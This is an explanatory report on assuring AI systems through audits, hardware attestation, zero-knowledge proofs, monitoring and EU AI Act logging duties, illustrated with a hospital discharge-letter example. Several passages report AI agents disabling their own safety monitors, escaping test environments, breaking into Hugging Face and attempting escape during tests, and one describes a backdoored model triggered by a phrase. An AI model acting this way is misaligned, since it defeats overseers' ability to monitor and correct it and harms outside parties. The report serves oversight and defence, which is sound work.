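Auditors need expertise as well as independence. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few people have these skills, developers compete to hire them, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Excluding all the shareholders would leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let them take lesser roles if they disclosed their holdings.

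Brundage and colleagues would also train academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. Accounting and consulting firms could supply staff and experience of handling confidential records, and hire specialists in AI or biology for particular tasks. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, because otherwise each firm could assume that another had checked the difficult parts. They also suggest some legal protection for auditors, because a small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin it.

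More auditors would not help much without something definite to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing has run ahead of the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor of that risk therefore has to rely mostly on other people's judgement, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the state of the science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

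Cotra's objection is much weaker for most security claims. If a developer says that two people must approve every copy of the weights, an auditor can check the access records or try to make a copy alone. Firms that test defences by attacking them have done this kind of work for decades. The hospital could therefore have a useful audit of how a developer protects its records well before anyone can audit the risk of losing control of AI. It would have to wait longer for an audit of whether the model resists hidden instructions, because the science there is about as unsettled as Cotra describes.

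### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit makes an AI system safer only if somebody fixes the problems it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Casper, Singh and two colleagues in November 2026, is the first large count of how often that visibly happens. It covers 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identifies 1,120 separate findings.

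Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had set criteria in advance for a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

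The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding, so quiet fixes were counted as no response. But even if developers quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, would remain unfixed. Customers also can't rely on an unannounced fix. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes.

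Brundage and colleagues would not count most of the 449 reports as audits. The auditors they describe would normally let the company fix problems before publication. That should raise the share of problems that get fixed, but it also gives the company a chance to argue that a problem is not worth mentioning. A good audit report would therefore list what the auditor found, what the company changed and whether the auditor tested the change.

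### Insurance and purchasing as incentives

Developers don't have to pay for an audit just because a hospital wants one, but insurers could make it worth the money. Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't estimate the risk, and an audit would give them something to base a price on. If an insurer charged each of 1,000 hospitals $5,000 a year less for using an audited model, the model would be worth a total of $5 million a year more to those hospitals, which is several times the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit.

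This works only if the discount reflects a real difference in risk. Insurers have not yet seen enough AI claims to know which audits predict fewer losses, so they might give discounts for audits that don't indicate lower risk. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. They want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, so that companies know whether their existing policies cover it.

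Governments can also use their power as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses, such as health and defence. A single hospital has little influence over a developer with hundreds of millions of users, but a national health service or a group of hospitals that buys together might have enough. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to governments.

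A developer could satisfy a contract that asked only for "an independent audit" with a three-week AAL-1 review of a different model. The hospitals would therefore need to specify the assurance level and the systems they use, ask to see which findings the developer had not yet fixed, and require notice of any change that made the audit out of date.

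## Proof from hardware and cryptography

A contract can require a developer to announce any change that makes an audit out of date, but the hospital would still have to trust the developer to announce every such change. Hardware and cryptography can replace some of this trust with checks that the hospital's own computers run on every request. These checks cover a narrow set of facts, mainly which software is running and which model produced an answer, and most of them still require trusting someone, such as the chip maker.

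Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted, so in principle the hospital could send its records in a form that the developer couldn't read. But *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, found that the best known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI. The computer that runs the model therefore has to work on unencrypted records, and the hospital needs to know what else that computer does with them.

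### How remote attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. It is called remote attestation when somebody checks the statement over a network. Attestation relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

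Suppose the hospital wants to send a record to a server that has suitable hardware:

1. The chip's manufacturer has built a secret signing key into the chip, which should never leave it, and has issued a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. That software creates a pair of encryption keys inside a protected area of memory, which the rest of the machine can't read.
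4. The hospital's computer sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the fingerprint and the server's public encryption key.
5. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the record with the server's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

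The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The log is a public list that the company can add to but can't remove entries from without outsiders noticing. Without it, the company could show researchers a harmless version of its software and run a different one on the servers that receive the hospital's records. The hospital's computer rejects any server whose software isn't in the log, so the company would have to list the altered version publicly. The company could still list a bad version, so the log protects people only if somebody inspects the listed software.

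### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some AI features on Apple's phones and computers need models too large to run on the device. Since 2024, Apple has run these models on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that an ordinary cloud company may accidentally break a promise not to record users' data, for example if an engineer records thousands of requests while fixing a fault. Apple therefore removed many of the tools that engineers would use, including general logging and remote login for staff. Each restart also destroys the keys to any data left in storage.

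The user's device encrypts a request only for servers that have a valid certificate and whose fingerprints match an entry in Apple's public log. Apple also publishes every version of the software that it puts into service. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the source code Apple has released includes the program that runs these checks on the user's device. Researchers can run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac, search it for flaws and claim a reward.

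Publishing the software has already allowed an outsider to find at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher at the company used Apple's research tools to find a weakness in the software that sets up each server, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), states that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Attestation could not have revealed the weakness because it was in Apple's own approved software, so the fingerprint of a server running an affected version would still have matched the log.

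Users still have to trust Apple in several ways. For example, Apple can publish a version of the software up to 90 days after adding that version's fingerprint to the log, so a phone can send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. But listing a bad version would be risky for Apple, because it couldn't quietly delete the entry afterwards.

Apple also designs the chips, inspects the servers and issues their certificates. An outside observer monitors part of this process, and an independent auditor reports every quarter on the controls over it. Apple states that the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. Apple also writes the phone's software, and an update that removed the checks would make the log useless to anyone who installed it.

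In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using chips from Nvidia and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that attestation there depends on at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak users' data, so someone who stole one manufacturer's signing key couldn't fake it with that key alone. Apple was still phasing in some of the protections over the summer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the machines so that outsiders could inspect the software too.

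### Google's and Meta's systems

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) introduced a similar service and described users' data as "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". At first, outsiders could verify much less of this than they could with Apple's system. Google published the fingerprints of its server programs but not the programs. Its internal systems checked the attestations and released a key to each approved server. A user's phone could confirm that a server had the key, but the user had to trust that Google had done the checks.

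Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days in total reviewing the system. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it protected users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data, for instance by having its central gatekeeper approve altered software. They considered this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model, and they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. Google's description is therefore fair if it refers to employees acting alone, but too strong if it also covers the company itself or a government that could compel the company to act.

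Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit in September 2026. Users' devices will be able to check the software before they send any data. Google also plans to let Private AI Compute remember users' information, though until then the service had erased everything at the end of each task. Only the user's devices will hold the keys to this memory. Stored data still gives attackers more to target, because breaking into a server with no memory exposes only the requests it is handling at the time.

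Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Meta has Cloudflare maintain the public log and Fastly run a relay between users and Meta. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help to rewrite the log.

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that undermined attestation itself:

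- The fingerprint left out some of the settings that controlled the server. A malicious insider at Meta could have changed them to make it run harmful code, and the attestation would still have matched.
- The signed reports contained no fresh random number, so someone who broke into one server once could have impersonated it indefinitely.
- Users' apps relied on the chip's own report of which security updates it had, which an attacker who controlled an outdated chip could have falsified.

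Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch, including these three, and partly fixed four more. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concluded that protected hardware can make private AI services possible, but that other companies are likely to make similar mistakes. The Trail of Bits and NCC Group reviews of Meta's system listed 49 weaknesses in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. That total doesn't show that Meta's system was worse than Google's, because the reviewers examined different parts of each system.

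| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | The server software, some source code and the log | Only fingerprints at first; a fuller public record since September 2026 | A log kept by Cloudflare; rebuilding the software to check it was still difficult |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's internal systems at first; users' devices in future | The user's app |
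| Whom users still have to trust | Apple, for the phone's software and most of the chips | Google as a whole | Meta for the app, and AMD and Nvidia for the chips |

All three are consumer services, so the hospital couldn't use them to write discharge letters. But cloud companies rent similar hardware to businesses, and a supplier could build its own product on it.

### What fails when somebody has physical access

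Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some of the hardware that these systems depend on. If an attacker can read a server's protected memory, the claim that nobody else can see its data is false. An attacker who also extracts the chip's signing key can sign a report that names approved software while running something else, which makes that chip's attestations worthless. The public log and the attestations of other, intact chips remain valid.

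This is a problem because the company that runs the servers has the easiest physical access to them and is often the party the hospital most wants to check. Meta had to add controls over which processors its system would trust. Apple seals its servers with tamper switches and tries to limit what an attacker could gain from any one server. Requests carry no information about who sent them, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers.

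Suppose a service has 10,000 servers and encrypts each request so that only five of them can read it, spreading requests evenly across the servers. An attacker who controlled one server could read about one request in 2,000. If a hospital sent 40,000 letters a year through the service, about 20 would be exposed, and the attacker couldn't choose which ones. Those patients' privacy would still be breached, but this is far better than losing every record through one shared password.

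### Attested audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using attestation to let an auditor test a model confidentially and then prove to customers that they are using the same model:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a set of test questions and a program for marking the answers.
2. The auditor and the developer each check the attestation of a protected server. The auditor sends it the encrypted test, and the developer sends it the encrypted weights.
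3. The server runs the test. It publishes the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model and the test, and the chip signs the whole statement.
4. When a customer later sends a request to another protected server, that server calculates the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and stops if it doesn't match the one in the log.
5. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement that connects it to the request, the model and the test score.

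The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. If the developer retrains the model, the fingerprint changes and the old score no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues wanted audit findings to lapse automatically this way. For the hospital, the fingerprints would also have to cover the filters and instructions around the model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, compressed to fit the server's memory. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. A 500-token discharge letter would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The main reason was that the protected server had no AI chip. Schnabl and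 colleagues expected that a version running on protected AI chips might cost only about five times as much as normal.

Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, which in this case was Amazon. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would let each customer choose which maker to trust, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one machine could expose the weights and the questions.

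In August 2026, Google DeepMind ran a pilot of this kind of secret testing on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, meant to keep both the test questions and the model's weights confidential, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). Because that model is small and older, the pilot is better evidence that developers are interested than that they could test their most capable models this way.

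Even regular attested tests would not tell an auditor everything the higher assurance levels require. A server can prove which model it is running, but no number of these proofs can show that the developer has no other models on other servers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. If an auditor's report contains the same commitment, the customer knows that the audited model produced the answer. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trusting a chip.

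The customer can check the proof without repeating the calculation because random checks can expose a wrong result with much less computation. Much of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose somebody claims that table *A* times table *B* equals table *C*, and each has 4,000 rows and columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* in the usual way takes 4,000³, or 64 billion, multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list *r* of 4,000 zeros and ones and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes only 3 × 4,000², or 48 million, multiplications.

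If *C* is wrong, each such test has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error. Twenty tests would miss it less than once in a million (0.5²⁰) and would still need only about 1.5% as many multiplications as the full calculation. Proof systems for AI use more elaborate random checks and add cryptography that hides the numbers.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *DiFR* (2025) uses earlier results to estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. The estimate multiplies the time for one token by 2,000, so a method that could prove a whole answer at once might be much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the zkLLM system on a smaller model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported faster times in October for a system designed to prove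 facts about training.

| Source of the figure | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, on a general-purpose system | 7 billion | One token of an answer | 44 minutes |
| *DiFR*, on zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 13 minutes, plus 16 for the commitment |
| *Towards Verifiable AI*, on zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes |
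| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes |

These figures come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea of progress. Checking a proof is much quicker than producing it, and took 2.4 seconds for zkLLM on the smaller model. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model with 104 times as many weights took only 8.3 times as long, which is encouraging for larger models. But 13 billion weights take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a leading model's weights fill terabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer, so many computers can work at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing.

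Methods that need less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes an alternative that prepares its commitment in about 6 milliseconds and lets the customer check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. It is fast because it reveals only the numbers along one path through the model, including the weights on that path. This can miss a change made elsewhere, so the method is closer to a spot check than a full proof. A developer that answered many checks would also gradually reveal some of its weights.

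A zero-knowledge proof of a model's output also doesn't keep the hospital's records private. The developer has to read a record to run the model on it, and could keep or sell a copy without affecting the proof. Attestation can address both problems, because the fingerprint covers the software that handles the records as well as the model. Of the two, only attestation is currently fast enough for everyday use with large models.

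### A perfectly attested model with a backdoor

Suppose all of this technology worked perfectly and cost nothing, but somebody had poisoned the model's training data so that whenever a referral letter contains a certain phrase, the model leaves the patient's allergies out of the discharge letter. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the weights, backdoor included. It matches the fingerprints in the log and the auditor's report because the auditor tested the same model, but the auditor missed the backdoor because no test happened to include the phrase. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the committed weights produced the dangerous letter.

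Attestation shows which model ran, not whether it is safe, so every check can succeed and every signed statement can be true even when the model is unsafe. If tests and scanners miss hidden behaviour in a model, attestation won't reveal it. Attestation also doesn't help against hidden instructions in a document such as a referral letter, because a model that obeys them is still the approved model running approved software.

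Attestation does make some attacks harder. A dishonest developer couldn't give auditors a clean model and the hospital a poisoned one, because the fingerprints would differ. An intruder couldn't swap the weights on a server after the audit, either. An attacker would have to plant the backdoor before the audit, in the one version that everybody examines, and keep it hidden from all of them.

The signed statements would also be useful after somebody discovered the backdoor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use them after an accident to prove which model was driving. The hospital could likewise identify the letters the poisoned version wrote. If it sends 40,000 letters a year and used that version for three weeks, its staff would have to recheck about 2,300 letters instead of all 40,000.

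The hospital should also ask where the protected part of the system ends. A developer could run its model on attested servers with published software and an audited fingerprint, and send each finished letter back to the hospital's supplier. If the supplier then stored the letters on its old server, behind the shared password, every attestation would still succeed.

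## Monitoring systems in use

Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use to detect attacks, failures and changes. If a supplier set up an old server the day after an auditor left, only continued monitoring would find it. Monitoring ranges from software that searches millions of agent sessions for signs of misbehaviour to a doctor who checks a few discharge letters every Friday.

### When an audit finding should lapse

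An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when any of those conditions is no longer met.

Suppose an auditor finds that the hospital's agent cannot send records outside the hospital. The finding might depend on four conditions:

| Condition | How somebody would notice a change |
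|---|---|
| The agent has no permission to send email | Software compares its permissions with the audited list every hour |
| The filter on outgoing text is on | Software sends a harmless test message every hour |
| The model is the version that the auditor tested | The model's fingerprint changes, which triggers a new review |
| Two people approve any new permission | The auditor interviews staff once a year and after any serious incident |

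This follows the mix that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Automatic checks cover settings that can change at any moment, reviews follow major releases and serious incidents, and periodic deep assessments cover things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

An expiry date alone is a poor substitute for such conditions. If the developer and the supplier together make three changes a week, and each change has a 2% chance of making the finding false, the chance that the finding still holds is about 48% after 12 weeks and 36 changes (0.98³⁶), and about 4% after a year. Conditions can also be too strict. If every change cancelled the finding, it would lapse three times a week, and the hospital would soon ignore the notices.

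### Who can watch what

Four kinds of observer could do the monitoring, and they see different things:

| Observer | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Activity on the computers it runs, including agents it uses only internally | What customers do with the answers |
| Deployer | Its own requests, the answers, and what agents do in its own systems | Other customers' sessions and the developer's internal agents |
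| Independent monitor | What the developer agrees to show | What the developer leaves out |
| State | Its own tests, companies' reports, and records it has the power to demand | Records it doesn't know to ask for |

Agents that a developer uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to see. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest severity level. OpenAI checked the sessions after the agents had acted, but thought faster checks might eventually run before they act.

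OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported. This is limited evidence of how much the monitor catches, because misbehaviour that employees notice may also be easy for software to detect. The comparison does not cover sessions that both missed.

In October 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems built to catch their misbehaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A monitor therefore needs to run where the agents cannot change it, and somebody has to check regularly that it is still running.

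Independent monitors may get deep access but little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they faced more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, plus 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. If all three had worked ten hours a day, they would have had about nine seconds for each item.

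The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They didn't believe it had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this. They also concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May.

People with no special access can study the AI transcripts that users publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, found 698 incidents of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the count rose 4.9-fold over the period. These counts are useful as an early warning, but people are more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones, so 698 in 180,000 is not the rate in ordinary use. The rise could also partly reflect more people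 using agents and posting about them.

Governments can run their own tests. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These tests reveal little about what the same models do in a hospital or on a developer's own computers.

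According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU's AI Office can demand information and carry out inspections when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The hospital's supplier rents its model from another company, so national authorities would normally be responsible for its system.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer's agents run ten million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless sessions.

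Now suppose that a slower and more expensive check examines each alarm before any person sees it. This could be a larger AI model, or one of the interpretability tools that Anthropic already uses in some of its monitors. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, the day looks very different:

| Per day | Monitor alone | Monitor and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions that reach a reviewer | 95 | About 86 |
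| Harmful sessions missed | 5 | About 14 |
| False alarms that reach a reviewer | About 10,000 | About 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 30% |
| Reviewers needed, at ten minutes an alarm | About 210 | 6 |

The developer misses nearly three times as many harmful sessions, but six people can review the remaining alarms carefully. If 210 people read false alarms all day, they might only glance at many of the 95 real alarms and misjudge them. The 2% figure could be optimistic, because the second check covers only sessions that the monitor has already flagged as suspicious. An attacker who can fool one AI model may also be able to fool the other.

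OpenAI's system produced 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which is too few to overwhelm its reviewers. But so few alerts could mean that the monitor is accurate, that misbehaviour is rare, or that the alert threshold is too high.

It's hard to find out which, because the missed sessions are hidden among millions of harmless ones. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would have only about a 0.5% chance of including any of the five that the monitor missed. A developer can instead stage harmful sessions and count how many the monitor catches. Staged sessions give real evidence, but only about the kinds of misbehaviour testers have thought of.

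The same monitor would be much more practical at the hospital. If the hospital produces 40,000 letters a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 40 false alarms, or fewer than one a week. Nearly all the alarms would still be false, but a doctor could check every one before the letter went out. The doctor could also look at the patient's notes, which a reviewer at the developer shouldn't be able to see.

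### Tens of thousands of episodes

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026). The episodes included attempts to get past safeguards, escape test environments and avoid monitors. Unnamed sources supplied the figure and expected it to grow. Most episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

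A small rate can produce a large number of escape attempts when companies run many tests. According to Mills, Anthropic and other companies each carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had designed those experiments so that the model couldn't complete its task without escaping, so 1.5% isn't a sound estimate for ordinary tests, let alone for customers' sessions.

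The tens of thousands also mix tests with real use, and failed attempts with successful ones. In an invented example, a developer runs 500,000 tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and 2% of them, or 10,000, succeed. Over the same period, its customers run ten million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The combined count is 10,100. If the developer doubles its testing, the count rises to 20,100, although the model is no more dangerous. If harmful customer sessions triple instead, the count rises by only 2%, to 10,300.

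A company that hardly tested its models would have the lowest count. The hospital should therefore ask for the number of harmful sessions in real use, the total number of sessions, and how the developer searched them. Test results are also useful, but only with a description of what the testers were trying to make the model do.

Developers have no common way to present these figures. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the field "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour across training, testing and use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI was developing its own framework and, in the meantime, reviewing cases by their severity and their effect on outsiders. Duties to report individual incidents wouldn't by themselves make two companies' totals comparable.

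### Logging and monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring of systems it classifies as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in critical infrastructure. The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that sells the system under its own name. In the hospital's case, that is the supplier.

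The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes and monitor the system in use. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think even correct use may create a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

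The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. This is called post-market monitoring, and it resembles how drug companies track side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed several of them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets out:

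| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Monitor the system and keep its logs | Deployer | The same two dates |
| Carry out post-market monitoring | Provider | Formally, since 2 August 2026 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

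The post-market monitoring duty took effect before the rules that the EU postponed because it is in a different chapter of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, which tracks the changes, lists the duty as in force for providers of AI in certain regulated products. The duty probably has little practical effect for now, because its main purpose is to show whether a system meets requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

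It is unclear whether the hospital's letter-writing system would count as high-risk. Steptoe explains that AI is a safety component if its failure could endanger health, but not if it is used only for functions such as user assistance or efficiency. The supplier could argue that its system only saves typing, and the hospital could reply that leaving an allergy out of a letter might kill a patient.

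The duties leave gaps even where they apply. For most systems, the Act doesn't list exactly what a log must contain, so a log might omit which documents an agent had read. Six months is also short, since skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. And because the hospital rents its model over the internet, someone else controls many of the most useful logs.

### Do organisations know which AI systems they run?

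An organisation can monitor only the systems it knows about. *The State of AI Risk Management in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 650 senior security leaders by the Purple Book Community, a group of security professionals. About 90% of organisations believed they had visibility into their AI systems, and 86% claimed a complete inventory. Yet 59% knew or suspected staff were using AI tools without approval.

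If these percentages are for the same organisations, at least 45% (86 + 59 − 100) claimed a complete inventory while knowing or suspecting that it was incomplete. Underhill explains that the inventories often cover only approved tools. They can also miss AI features inside other software, such as a scheduling program that gained a chatbot in an update.

HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bug bounty, surveyed 303 security leaders for *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*. Of these, 94% had expanded their use of AI that year, but only 66% formally tested most of their AI systems. Organisations that tested most of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an AI-related attack or vulnerability. That may be because testing works, but organisations that test thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways.

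HackerOne sells security testing, so it benefits if customers worry about untested systems. Underhill names no sponsor for the other survey, but the executive who commented on it in the press release works for ArmorCode, which sells security software. The exact percentages therefore deserve some suspicion. The admission by 59% is more believable than the claims of good visibility, because security leaders have little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

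Records of what the systems did may be no better. Most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping logs, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that they often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The hospital could test its own records in an afternoon by picking one discharge letter from last month and asking for the model version, the documents the agent read and the approver's name.

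### Privacy and the power of the observer

Monitoring a system often means reading what people have written to it. In the example with ten million sessions, adding the second check would reduce the number of harmless sessions a developer's staff read from about 3.7 million a year to about 73,000. More accurate monitoring therefore protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time, though staff would still read many private conversations.

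Logs can themselves expose sensitive data. A full log of the hospital's agent would contain a copy of every record the agent opened, so a thief could get those records by stealing the log. Courts can also demand logs, and OpenAI had to hand over more than 20 million chats this way. The AI Act partly accounts for this risk by letting data protection law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

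The hospital could record only which files the agent opened, when it opened them and where it sent anything. Such a log would reveal a mass leak of records, but not that a letter had left out an allergy.

Privacy and monitoring conflict more in services such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keep no general logs, so nobody can search past requests for signs of an attack. A company could run the monitor inside the protected hardware and release only its alerts, and attestation would show users which monitor was running. But somebody would still have to read the flagged sessions to find out which alerts were real.

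Critics of surveillance worry about political misuse as well as leaks. A few developers handle the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. With a small change to its instructions, a monitor that flags requests about biological weapons could flag criticism of a government, and users would have no way to tell. Giving the state access to the results would add an outside check on the developer, but it would also let the state watch the public.

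The AI Act's monitoring duties are weaker where the state uses AI. The deployer's duty to monitor and the provider's duty to collect data both exclude sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. This secrecy may protect police investigations, but it also means that fewer outsiders can observe AI systems that can lead police to identify the wrong person.

These objections are strongest against reading ordinary users' conversations and much weaker against outside monitoring of the agents that a developer uses internally to write code and run experiments, because most of what those agents do is the company's own work. The hospital could, without contradiction, demand that outsiders monitor those agents and refuse to let outsiders read its patients' letters.

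## Reporting and investigating incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not realise this until a week after the attack ended, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. When monitoring fails this way, outsiders depend on what people report afterwards and on whether anyone independent checks it.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

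OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of these dates:

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching parts of the internet that it shouldn't |
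| 27 June | An automatic alert leads responders to a hacking test. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
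| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. It finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
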